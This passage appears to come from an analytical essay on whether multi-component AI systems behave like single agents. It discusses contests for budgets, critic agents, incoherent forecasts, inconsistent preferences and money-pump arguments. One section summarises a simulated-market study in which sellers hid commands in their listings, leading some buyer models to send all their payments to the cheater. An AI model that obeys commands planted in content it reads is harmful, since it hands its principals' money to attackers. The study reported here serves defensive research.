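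The result depends on several assumptions. The prize has a fixed size, and every contestant values it equally and knows that the others do. They choose their effort at the same time and care only about expected net gain, which each extra unit of effort reduces by the same amount for everyone. Doubling one's effort has the same effect on the odds as halving everyone else's. The effort produces nothing except a better chance of winning.

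Changing these assumptions can greatly change the loss. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, show that two contestants who value the prize at V₁ and V₂ together spend V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂). If the $1,000 is worth its full value to the delivery component but only $250 to the price component, they spend $200 between them. The loss also shrinks if extra effort has diminishing returns. In Corchón's version of the formula, the loss halves if a component must spend four times as much as its rival to be twice as likely to win.

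A stricter allocator increases waste. If the highest spender always wins, equally matched contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth on average, however many there are. When each extra unit of effort takes more resources than the last, the share of the prize's value that they spend depends on the prize's size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives an example in which contestants spend a small fraction of a small prize's value but more than a large prize is worth.

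The amount wasted also depends on how a company divides its budget. By the basic formula, four components that compete for $1,000 waste $750. If the company reserves $500 for each of two pairs, each pair wastes $250, and the total falls to $500. If the pairs must first compete for their shares, that contest adds to the waste. *Distributional Conflict in Organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2002) models this trade-off in companies with several divisions, and finds that they may waste less on internal conflict than companies with a single tier, even though they have more occasions for it.

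### Whether AI components would compete this way

This happens only if a component adjusts its spending to its chances of winning. A fixed forecasting model would not, although it might start producing longer reports if the engineers kept retraining it on the reports that won the money. Agents built on language models can adjust as they go, but there is little evidence about how they behave in such contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and found no published comparison for Tullock's contest or for the version in which the highest spender wins.

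Results from other games are mixed. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into the equilibrium when they played several rounds and both sides could gain. Such agents might waste less than half of the prize. But Teo's other 2026 paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that the rate of cooperation varied 48-fold between models in a benchmark of 25 models and 38 games. It concludes from this and another study that capable models play close to equilibrium.

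Teo's own experiments used open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a game where players could contribute to a common fund or keep their money, people gave less as the rounds went on, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models also cooperated more when the game had no fixed end. The components of a purchasing system interact every month with no fixed end, which may favour restraint. A builder who swaps one model for another could still get very different behaviour from the same design.

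Even among people, the model may overstate the waste. Tullock noticed that lobbyists spent less than the value of the favours at stake would suggest. Hillman and Long explain that this spending is hard to measure, because nobody records most of it and the winners attribute their success to merit. A company can measure the waste in its own composite much more easily, because its computing bills show how much each component's arguments cost.

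### Opposition that catches errors

Some conflict between components is useful to the client, as Drexler argued about services that propose and criticise. When a critic rejects an order, the component that proposed it scores worse, but the client wants good timber at a fair price, not a high score for that component.

The most direct evidence comes from *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, in which Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) at Isotopes AI describe their own financial analysis system. It has more than 50 agents with "common goals, but opposing incentives". A planner pushes for completeness, an executor for a practical solution and a critic for correctness. The paper uses "coherence" to mean that the results form a unified whole, not that the system has consistent preferences.

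The planner writes the success criteria before any work begins, and the user approves the plan. Other agents carry out the plan by writing and running code. Critics check the results against the criteria, and any critic can veto the work and send it back. An agent can't approve its own work. The critics run on models from different providers than the agents that write the code, so they are less likely to miss the same errors. If the work keeps failing or the critics contradict each other, the system refers the decision to a person.

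Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 sessions with real users. In 130 of them, the work passed at the first attempt. In another 351, critics sent the work back, nearly always because of faulty code, and the agents repaired it. Users rejected the results of the remaining 41. In the 392 sessions that needed further attempts, those attempts used 38.6 per cent of the credits that customers paid for, adding about 63 per cent to the cost of the first attempts. The 38.6 per cent excludes what the critics cost during the first attempt. The hardest 109 sessions, with at least six extra attempts each, accounted for 68 per cent of the spending on retries.

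The team also compared the system with a single model on one task, matching nine invoices against an expense report to find a $40 discrepancy. The single model succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and was equally confident in all of them. When the researchers asked it to check its work in five trials where it had been right, it switched to a wrong answer in three. The full system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials but took about four minutes, compared with one or two for the single model.

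These results make it plausible that critics are worth the resources they use, but don't establish how much their opposition contributes. If the two systems were equally reliable, so few trials would still produce a gap at least this large in the full system's favour about 8 per cent of the time. The full system also differs from the single model in its planning, data handling and mix of models, any of which could have helped. All the sessions involved financial analysis, where it is often clear whether an answer is right.

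The largest gap is that the researchers could not measure how often critics rejected good work. They treat every session in which a critic intervened as one that contained an error. If a critic rejects a correct table and the agents make three more attempts at it, the session counts as a successful repair. Some of the 351 repairs may therefore be the same kind of waste as in the storeroom, with one agent undoing another's good work.

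The agents in this system also share a goal. They differ on what to check, but all must follow the same user-approved criteria. The study is therefore better evidence for giving components opposed roles than for leaving them with unrelated goals.

### What the owner would pay for

Waste and checking can look identical from inside a composite, since both involve one component blocking or reversing another's work. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the system's owner, knowing what the conflict costs, would pay for it because it catches errors. If an undetected mistake in the invoices costs the furniture maker $40, critics that raise the success rate from 60 to 90 per cent save it an average of $12 each time, and they are worth paying for if they cost less than that. If the mistake costs only 10 cents, the same critics save an average of 3 cents and would be a waste of money.

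The heater and cooler fail this test. Their conflict catches no mistake, and it produces a temperature that the owner could have had without running either machine. The conflict could reveal a broken thermometer if one component reads 19°C while the other reads 23°C, but comparing the readings would reveal the fault just as well with both machines off.

Whether the contest for the $1,000 is wasteful depends on what the components buy with their spending. The delivery component might pay for a better forecast of late shipments, which may improve the allocator's decision, or for a longer report with the same content, which gives the company nothing. Corchón similarly distinguishes contests that produce nothing for society, such as a fight over a monopoly, from contests such as research races. A planner concerned with welfare would stop the first kind and might subsidise the second.

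Competition that produces useful evidence can still cost more than the evidence is worth. Suppose the evidence from both components makes the allocator's decision worth $200 more on average than a coin toss, but the components spend $500 producing it, because each spends to improve its odds of winning regardless of how much the allocator learns. The company ends up $300 worse off than if it had tossed a coin. The components could agree to spend less, but one that values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival gains more from the contest than from a coin toss, so it would have no reason to accept a coin toss instead. The owner could cap each component's spending at $50 without their agreement. This would reduce the cost to $100, and if that buys most of the useful evidence, the company comes out ahead with both components still competing.

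## How much inconsistency costs in tests of AI systems

Most studies of inconsistency in AI test one model at a time. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, tested the forecasts of composites. In the opening example, one component gives a Republican election win a probability of 0.6 and another gives a Democratic win 0.6. If one of the two parties must win, a composite that buys a $1 ticket on each at these prices pays $1.20 for a certain return of $1. Questioning either component alone would not reveal this guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch book, because each would give the party it was pricing a 0.4 chance of losing, and its own prices would add up to $1.

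### Measuring how far forecasts conflict

Kotawala's measure, the compositional residual, is the distance between the list of probabilities that the composite quotes, one for each question, and the closest list that a coherent set of beliefs could produce. For 0.6 and 0.6, the closest coherent list is 0.5 and 0.5, so the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Kotawala first corrects any incoherence within each component's own answers, so the residual reflects only conflicts between components.

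When m quotes should add up to 1 but add up to S, the residual is

|S − 1| / √m,

as long as the correction leaves no quote below zero. An outsider who trades a $1 ticket on every question can then lock in a profit of |S − 1| dollars, which is √m times the residual. In one test, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock-market flotation by an American AI start-up in 2026. They answered 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71. These add up to 2.50, so the residual is 0.75, and a composite that bought all four tickets at those prices would pay $2.50 for $1.

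Suppose each question belongs to one component and the composite uses that component's answer unchanged. Kotawala also proves that coherent components then guarantee a coherent composite only if no logical relation links questions that belong to different components. For example, if one of the furniture maker's components forecasts timber prices and another forecasts staff sickness, any two coherent answers are compatible. But if one estimates the chance that supplier A will be cheapest in April and another estimates supplier B's chance, some pairs of answers will conflict. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not how often real components produce them.

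The problem disappears if every component answers every question and the composite averages the answers, because an average of coherent lists is also coherent. With four components, this takes four times as many queries, and avoiding the extra queries is one reason to divide questions among specialists.

### How often forecasts conflicted and what it cost

Kotawala took 469 sets of related questions about future events from an earlier study of forecasting and from Polymarket, a prediction market. A program randomly assigned each question to one of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano or Llama 3.3 70B. Doing this four times for each set gave 1,876 composite forecasts. Kotawala also tried assigning the questions by a fixed rule. The table shows how often the forecasts conflicted, with examples from the furniture maker.

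| Relation | Example | Conflicts, random assignment | Conflicts, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | exactly one of four suppliers will be cheapest | 94% | 36% |
| Negation | timber will rise; timber will not rise | 66% | 98.5% |
| Disjunction | A is late; B is late; at least one is late | 43% | 16% |
| Conjunction | A is late; B is late; both are late | 33% | 12% |

Partitions leave the least room for error, because all the quotes must add up to exactly 1. A conjunction allows a range of answers. The chance that both suppliers are late can't be higher than the chance for either one, or lower than the sum of the two chances minus 1. Partition conflicts fell under the fixed rule, which Kotawala attributes to one model getting all the candidates in a set. The same rule gave the two sides of a negation to different models, which nearly always disagreed.

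With $1 tickets, an outsider could have made a guaranteed profit of about 13 cents per composite forecast under random assignment and 11 cents under the fixed rule. This assumes the composite would trade with anyone at its quoted prices, which most forecasting systems do not do.

Inconsistency can also hurt an owner who only acts on the forecasts. Kotawala modelled a bettor who divides a fixed stake among the outcomes in proportion to the quotes, with one bet for each of 1,770 of the 1,876 composite forecasts, and compared the results with those from corrected quotes. The score for a bet is the natural logarithm of the share of the stake on the winner, measured in nats. The uncorrected quotes lowered the score by an average of 0.115 nats per bet, so a bettor with 50 cents of each dollar on the winner would typically have had about 56 cents there after the correction. In the 1,252 bets with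 exactly one winner, the average loss was 0.168 nats, or about 15 per cent of the share on the winner.

The 0.115 nats measure how much worse the uncorrected quotes were as a guide to dividing the dollar, not how much money an exploiter could take. The bettor never stakes more than the dollar, because dividing it in proportion to the quotes already makes the shares add up to 1. With quotes of 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor puts 50 cents on each party with or without the correction and loses nothing, although an outsider who could trade at those quotes would make 20 cents.

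Even that loss depends on a naive bettor, who uses the quotes without correcting them. Kotawala tried two other betting rules that make the quotes coherent before using them. With these rules, correcting the quotes in advance gained only 0.006 nats, and the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. A composite's forecasts can therefore conflict most of the time with almost no loss, if whatever acts on them first makes them coherent.

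The losses were also concentrated in the bets with large residuals. In the half with the smallest residuals, the correction made no difference. The next quarter lost 0.123 nats per bet, and the quarter with the largest residuals lost 0.221. Partitions made up 162 of the 1,252 bets with one winner, but they lost 0.60 nats each and accounted for nearly half of the total loss. An alarm set at a residual of about 0.15 would have gone off for a quarter of the bets and caught 91 per cent of those with the largest losses, so an owner could find most of the losses without checking every forecast by hand.

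### Why the components disagreed

Using four different models explains only part of the conflict. When Kotawala replaced them with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 to 60 per cent of the average residual remained, depending on the type of question. Random variation in the model's answers does not explain the rest. Taking 32 samples per question instead of 8 barely changed the residual in a test with three models, and conflicts remained when Haiku always gave its most likely answer. A model that sees one question by itself has no information about what the other answers must add up to.

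In another test, Kotawala showed each component the other outcomes in its set, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other components' quotes. The average residual across 20 partitions fell from 0.52 to 0.30, but the residual stayed positive in every partition. Because the components received the rule and the quotes together, the test can't separate their effects.

Conflicts were smaller in stronger models but no less frequent. Kotawala repeated the partition test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but it was positive in 97.8 per cent of cases, up from 94 per cent. Correcting the quotes still made them more accurate. It also raised the payoff by 0.107 nats, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.36, so the test does not show that incoherence still reduced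 the bettor's payoff.

Random assignment probably exaggerates the problem, because a real composite often has a planner, a component that decides which other component handles each part of a task. When Kotawala let Claude Haiku 4.5 plan 20 partitions and write instructions for the other models, the average residual was 0.113, about half of what random assignment gave on the same questions, though all 20 forecasts still conflicted. This test was small, but it is closer to a working product than the 1,876 simulated forecasts are. Those forecasts are better evidence that the conflicts can occur than of how large they usually are.

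Single models can also be open to Dutch books. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on logically related statements. For every model, an outsider's median guaranteed profit was below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for continuing. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, the median on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths was 0.43 to 0.48. On the paper's scale, a model certain of both a statement and its negation would score 0.5. As with Kotawala's partitions, a low typical loss hid a few kinds of question on which an exploiter could make a large profit.

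### Correcting the forecasts in a millisecond

The calculation that measures the residual also finds the closest coherent list of quotes. To remove the residual, the composite replaces its quotes with that list, a step called projection. For a partition, this usually means subtracting the same amount from every quote. In the flotation example, the excess is 1.50, so each of the four quotes falls by 0.375, to 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. Kotawala's program took about a millisecond per partition and made no further calls to the models.

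Projection also brings the quotes closer to the truth if the true probabilities are coherent. Let r be the composite's list, r′ the corrected list, p the true probabilities and ε the residual. Then

‖r′ − p‖² ≤ ‖r − p‖² − ε².

Suppose the Republicans' true chance is 0.7 and the Democrats' is 0.3. The squared distance from forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Correcting the forecasts to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces it to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, an improvement of exactly ε². In Kotawala's tests, correction made the forecasts more accurate for partitions, negations and conjunctions. It made them slightly less accurate for disjunctions, though that difference could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes it to some recorded outcomes that broke the logical rule the correction assumes.

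The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so an individual quote can get much worse. In the flotation example, projection cuts one sector's chance from 39 per cent to 1.5 per cent, only because the models gave the other three sectors such high numbers. A bettor who divided a dollar in proportion to the quotes would put almost 16 cents on that sector using the raw quotes, but 1.5 cents using the corrected ones. Kotawala warns that corrected quotes can imply high confidence and still be wrong, and recommends checking the components' accuracy separately.

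Some more obvious repairs worked less well. Giving the components web search results left the residual unchanged or larger in 20 of 30 partitions. Telling them about the partition reduced the average residual to 0.066, and asking another language model to reconcile the quotes reduced it to 0.028, but both methods sometimes increased the residual. A strong reasoning model acting as planner, with tools for questioning the specialists and submitting a final answer, removed every conflict in 200 trials. However, it needed nearly seven calls per question, while projection needs one.

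Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours projection, because the program receives an explicit list of the logical relations while the language models must work them out from text. Some composites pass structured forms between components, and engineers can get the relations from those. If the components exchange ordinary prose, someone would first have to identify which answers constrain each other, a problem Kotawala leaves open.

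The study's larger limitation for the argument about unified goals is that it measures beliefs, not goals. Logic requires the probabilities of rival outcomes to add up to 1, so a program can easily correct them by projection without favouring any component's aims or needing the components to share a goal. No such rule determines how many dollars a day's delay is worth, so projection would not fix the furniture maker's cycle of suppliers.

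### Inconsistent prices and attitudes to risk

Preferences are harder to test because no outside standard determines what they should be. One approach is to ask for the same preference in two ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the highest price the customer would pay for an item. Others described two items with their prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between the two.

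The answers should be consistent with each other. If a customer would pay up to $300 for one room and $240 for another, and both cost $200, the second room's price would have to fall by $60 to be equally attractive. A model that answers $20 is using at least two different valuations. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to average out random variation, then looked for the set of dollar values that best fit all the answers.

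No set of values fully fitted any model's answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, or about $8 to $18 for a flight. For hotels, it was 18.9 to 44.9 per cent, which is over $100 even for the most consistent model. The hotel questions involved only three different rooms and had a different structure, so the difference in error between hotels and flights may come from the test's design.

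The two ways of asking favoured opposite offers in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, 6 out of 48. Ford and colleagues tested single models, but they asked each question without giving the model any record of the others, as separate components calling the same model might. If the furniture maker's price component asked what each supplier's oak was worth while its supplier component asked for the price difference between them, the components could disagree about which oak to buy even though the same model answered both. A trader who could trigger either question might then charge the company to switch to one supplier and charge it again to switch back.

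The test did not compare the models with people, who also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. It also assumes that an item's value does not depend on how much money the customer has left. A customer with a strict budget could break that assumption without being inconsistent.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models chose more consistently between investments. They offered twelve models pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. Every model reliably favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Cycles were rare. When a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, it ranked the first above the third in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For eleven of the twelve models, the figure was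 at least 95 per cent.

The way the researchers presented the options mattered more. When both portfolios were identical, seven models put more than 99 per cent of the probability on one label. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are the same, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal in value. Adding a third portfolio clearly worse than both also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two over the other. In these tests, the models had to answer in one word without reasoning first, and several, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the study appeared.

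All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the strength of the aversion. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a company's pension fund can hold a safe portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, or a risky one with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. Qwen's formula values the safe portfolio at 4.6 and the risky one at 6.9. Ministral's values them at 3.6 and −1.4.

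A composite that used both models could lose money even though each model is almost perfectly consistent. If its router sent offers of risky portfolios to Qwen and offers of safe ones to Ministral, a broker could keep moving the fund between risky and safe portfolios and charge a small fee for every switch. As with Rabinowicz's married couple, separate decision-makers would be in charge of different trades.

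Buchanan and Foster also show that such a difference need not be permanent. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, one close to zero, and its choices closely matched both. A builder could use the same method to give all the components the same level of risk aversion. The components would then trade risk against return at the same rate, but many other rates would also have to match before the composite had a unified goal.

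### Whether more capable models are more coherent

If coherence increases with general ability, some inconsistencies may disappear as builders upgrade their components, even if no one tries to remove them. The best evidence for this comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

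More capable models had fewer cycles. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three events, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. A single list of utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and the larger models valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

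A low rate can still leave many cycles. Five hundred events form about 20.7 million groups of three, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 207,000 cycles, and a broker needs to find only one. The study did not measure how much the model would pay for each step, so it does not show whether a cycle would be worth finding.

The question format also limits what the results show about completeness. The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for having no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues take the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. But a person forced to choose between Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album would also pick one, perhaps the same one every time, without having a ranking that would hold if a small bonus were added to one of them.

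A more important finding for composites is that different models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train them on much of the same data. If so, a company that bought components from several developers might find that they already shared many values. This would bring a composite closer to a unified goal even if no one exploited or repaired its inconsistencies. The effect on the furniture maker could be small, however, because its components may agree on general questions such as property rights while one is still trained and instructed to minimise delay and another to minimise cost.

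Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a less tidy result using a different meaning of incoherence. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The incoherence score is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely unsystematic scores 1.

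Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because even among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning or more actions had more incoherent errors, although their average accuracy was similar. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size. Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy.

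Inconsistency can cause less error even as its share of the total error rises. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, 80 per cent of it variance. The incoherence score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The larger models in the study made fewer errors overall. Hägele and colleagues argue that the errors that remain on hard tasks are less likely to come from the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

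These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have a stable ranking when it answers short questions about its preferences and still act unpredictably during a long task. The other studies suggest that greater capability makes inconsistencies smaller without removing them. The stronger models in Kotawala's study had smaller residuals but conflicted just as often, and Opus 4.8 had more reversals in Ford and colleagues' test than any weaker model.

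Neither study of capability tested composites, but the work of Hägele and colleagues suggests that a composite's design could matter. Errors can accumulate along a chain of components that each act on the previous one's output, because each component adds steps. Combining the answers of components that attempt the same task separately can reduce errors instead. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers left about one thirty-second of it. Bias did not change. Averaging made the output more predictable without changing the goal behind it. The method works only if a composite can make many attempts before it acts, so the furniture maker can use it to forecast prices but can't place the same order 32 times and average the results.

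### Losing money to other agents

In practice, outsiders may find it easier to deceive a component than to look for its cycles. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models bought meals or building work for customers, while other models represented the sellers. Each buyer had to find the cheapest business that met all its customer's requirements. When the software showed them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

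The researchers then let some sellers cheat by claiming false awards, inventing customer reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands to the buyer's model in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen3-4B were more vulnerable, and hidden commands often led them to send all their payments to the cheating seller.

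The seller here profits from false information rather than from an inconsistency in what the buyer wants, so this is not a money pump. Giving every component the same goal would therefore do little to prevent it. If the furniture maker's supplier component accepts a false report that every other timber firm has closed, it will order from the fraudster whether its goal is a low price, punctual delivery or both. A separate component that checks the report could help more, especially if it runs on a model that the same trick does not fool.

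Another weakness is closer to inconsistency, because the buyers' choices depended on the order in which offers arrived. They took the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and conclude that sellers could gain more from speed than from better offers. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to deceive, always took the first proposal in some of the tests.

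The buyers also did worse when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total customer benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, however many there were. Bansal and colleagues suggest that poor matches filled the models' context and made the buyers more likely to receive a bad proposal early, which they then tended to accept.

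Each buyer in these tests was a single model, so the figures show what one component might lose, not how a composite would respond. The businesses and customers were artificial, and neither side could learn from earlier sales. Real sellers could find out which buyers accept the first offer and charge those buyers more, and the buyers' owners could require three quotes before any purchase.

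## Whether a composite can avoid exploitation without one goal

Suppose the furniture maker gives its delivery component and its price component a veto over every change of contract. The delivery component ranks contracts only by delivery time, and the price component ranks them only by price. The company has a contract for timber in 10 days at $1,000, and a broker offers timber in 5 days for $1,200. The price component vetoes the swap. If the company had started with the fast contract, the delivery component would have vetoed a swap to the slow one. The composite therefore keeps whichever of the two contracts it starts with.

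No broker can lead this composite through a full cycle of swaps. A swap goes through only if neither component ranks the result as worse. After a full cycle, the company would have its original contract and less money, which the price component ranks as worse. That component must therefore have ranked the result of at least one swap as worse, and it would have vetoed that swap. This argument holds only if each component's ranking reflects every difference. Rabinowicz's delivery component ignored differences of a single day, so it could lose two days over two swaps without opposing either.

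John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives the example of a committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and every change needs both votes. The committee would swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for one with both, but it would never swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse.

No single utility function describes such choices. If either of the furniture maker's contracts, fast or slow, had the higher utility, the company would swap the other for it. If the two were equal, a $10 discount on either would be enough to make the company swap, but it still refuses both swaps at that discount. Some assignments of numbers agree with every swap the committee accepts, but they also rank the fast and slow contracts, and nothing in the composite determines which should come first.

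Wentworth argues that the pizza example generalizes. If there are finitely many options, any preferences without cycles match those of some committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The committee needs as many members as the smallest set of rankings for which the composite prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking places it higher. The pizza example needs two. If a composite's preferences have no cycles, it therefore acts like a committee, but that committee could have one member or many.

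Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, but a market generally has no utility function, because what it holds at given prices depends on which traders have the money, which depends on earlier trades. The furniture maker's composite would work the same way if each component had its own budget. Whether it bought fast or cheap timber in June would depend on which component had money left.

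### Pumps for options without a ranking

If an agent does not rank two options, a small change in the price of one can leave the agent open to exploitation. In a money pump that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the second offer is a slightly worse version of what the agent had at the start, called a souring. In a related pump, the second offer is a slightly better version, called a sweetening. Both pumps are decision trees with two choices, and the agent reaches the second choice only if it accepts the first swap.

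| Pump | First choice | Second choice | Result to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | keep slow at $1,000 or take fast at $1,200 | keep fast or take slow at $1,010 | slow at $1,010, because slow at $1,000 was available |
| Sweetening | keep slow at $1,000 or take fast at $1,200 | keep fast or take slow at $990 | slow at $1,000, because slow at $990 was available |

A permissive composite accepts any swap unless the new contract is worse than the current one. It can't rank the fast contract against the slow one at any of these prices, so it accepts both swaps in the souring tree and loses $10. If the broker raises both prices by $10 on every lap, the composite can keep losing money indefinitely. In the sweetening tree, the same rule saves it $10.

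A strict composite, like Wentworth's committee, swaps only for something better, so it refuses the first offer in both trees. This protects it in the souring tree, but in the sweetening tree it pays $1,000 for a contract it could have had for $990. Thornley makes this objection to Wentworth's proposal. Nobody has exploited the composite, but it has followed a dominated strategy.

Knowing about both offers in advance doesn't solve the problem. The delivery component would veto the second swap once it had the fast contract, so the price component has good reason to veto the first. The company could save the $10 if the delivery component could commit in advance to approving the second swap. The possibility of such agreements later changed Wentworth's mind about how long a committee's separate goals would last.

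Thornley proposes a third rule, under which the composite keeps a record of the options it has turned down and never chooses an option worse than one of them. It may otherwise choose freely between options it can't rank. In the souring tree, it can keep the slow contract or take the fast one. If it takes the fast one, it has turned down slow timber at $1,000, so it will refuse the same timber at $1,010.

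The sweetening tree is harder for this rule. A composite that takes the fast contract may then get the slow one for $990. But the rule also lets it keep its original contract, because it has not turned anything down when it makes the first choice. The rule excludes this only if the composite knows that the $990 offer is coming and counts that offer among the things it would give up by keeping the original contract. Thornley does assume an agent that knows all the offers in advance and can reason backward from them.

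| Rule | Souring | Sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Swap unless the new contract is worse | loses $10 | saves $10 |
| Swap only for a better contract | keeps slow at $1,000 | misses the $10 saving |
| Never take a contract worse than one turned down | ends with slow at $1,000 or fast at $1,200 | safe only if it plans for the second offer |

### Keeping a record of refused offers

Thornley's rule works in a composite only if the components share the record. Suppose one component handles offers of fast timber and another handles offers of slow timber. When the $1,010 offer arrives, the component that handles it must know that the company has already given up the chance to buy the same timber for $1,000. The shared record must therefore include offers the company refused, whereas a log that protects against cycles needs to list only the suppliers the company has paid to leave.

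The record can still be short. If the company has turned down slow timber at both $1,000 and $1,010, it can delete the $1,010 entry, because any contract worse than the $1,010 one is also worse than the $1,000 one. A reader of Thornley's essay asked whether an agent could put the memory to better use. For a purchasing system, storing the record is probably a minor burden, and making every component check it before acting is a larger one.

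The rule also needs an exception for bad luck. Suppose the company gives up slow timber at $1,000 for the fast contract, and a fire then destroys the fast supplier's warehouse. Slow timber at $1,010 is now better than a contract for timber that will never come, but the rule forbids it. After a reader described a case like this, Thornley restricted the rule to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the refusal. But a timber market produces news every day. If any news cancelled the company's past refusals, a broker could wait a day and then offer the soured contract, so the engineers would have to specify which events cancel which refusals.

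Another objection is that the record might gradually complete the composite's preferences. Charlie Steiner argued in a comment that an agent with a long enough history of choices would look from outside as if it ranked everything. Thornley agreed that this could happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. If the company has turned down fast timber at $1,200 and slow timber at $1,000, it won't later accept either at a higher price. But it can still choose either way between fast timber at $1,150 and slow timber at $950, because the record sets a ceiling for each kind of contract without determining what five days are worth.

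### A pump that leaves no choice

In the souring tree, the company's preferences allow it to lose money but don't force it to. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a scheme that is meant to force the loss, called the Precaution Money Pump. In the furniture maker's case, the company starts with slow timber at $1,000, and the broker makes up to four offers in a known order:

1. Slow timber at $1,010.
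2. Slow timber at $1,020.
3. Fast timber at $1,200.
4. Fast timber at $1,210.

Accepting any offer ends the dealings, and refusing all four leaves the company with its original contract. The company might accept or refuse the last offer, because it doesn't rank slow timber at $1,000 against fast timber at $1,210. So if it refuses the third offer, it might end up paying $1,210 for fast timber, and it can't end up with anything it ranks above fast timber at $1,200. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent avoids such a risk, so the company would accept the third offer.

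The second offer then becomes a choice between slow timber at $1,020 and fast timber at $1,200, and the company might again choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it therefore risks getting slow timber at $1,020. Out of the same caution, the company accepts slow timber at $1,010 and pays $10 more than if it had refused everything.

A composite that follows Thornley's rule does not need this caution. Once it has refused fast timber at $1,200, it will never take it at $1,210, so it can safely refuse all four offers. A strict composite refuses them all anyway. The pump works only on an agent that ignores the options it has already passed up, and Gustafsson defends ignoring them as part of rationality. Thornley replies that an argument about advanced AI needs the prediction that such systems will in fact ignore those options. That prediction is easy to doubt for software, since engineers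 can write a program that checks a log of the options it has passed up.

Gustafsson also answers the objection that nobody could rank every pair of options. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and completeness similarly requires only a method for ranking any two options. This makes completeness feasible, but a method that ranked fast timber against slow would have to convert days into dollars. The furniture maker's two components contain no such conversion, so its engineers would have to decide to add one.

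### What the coherence theorems prove

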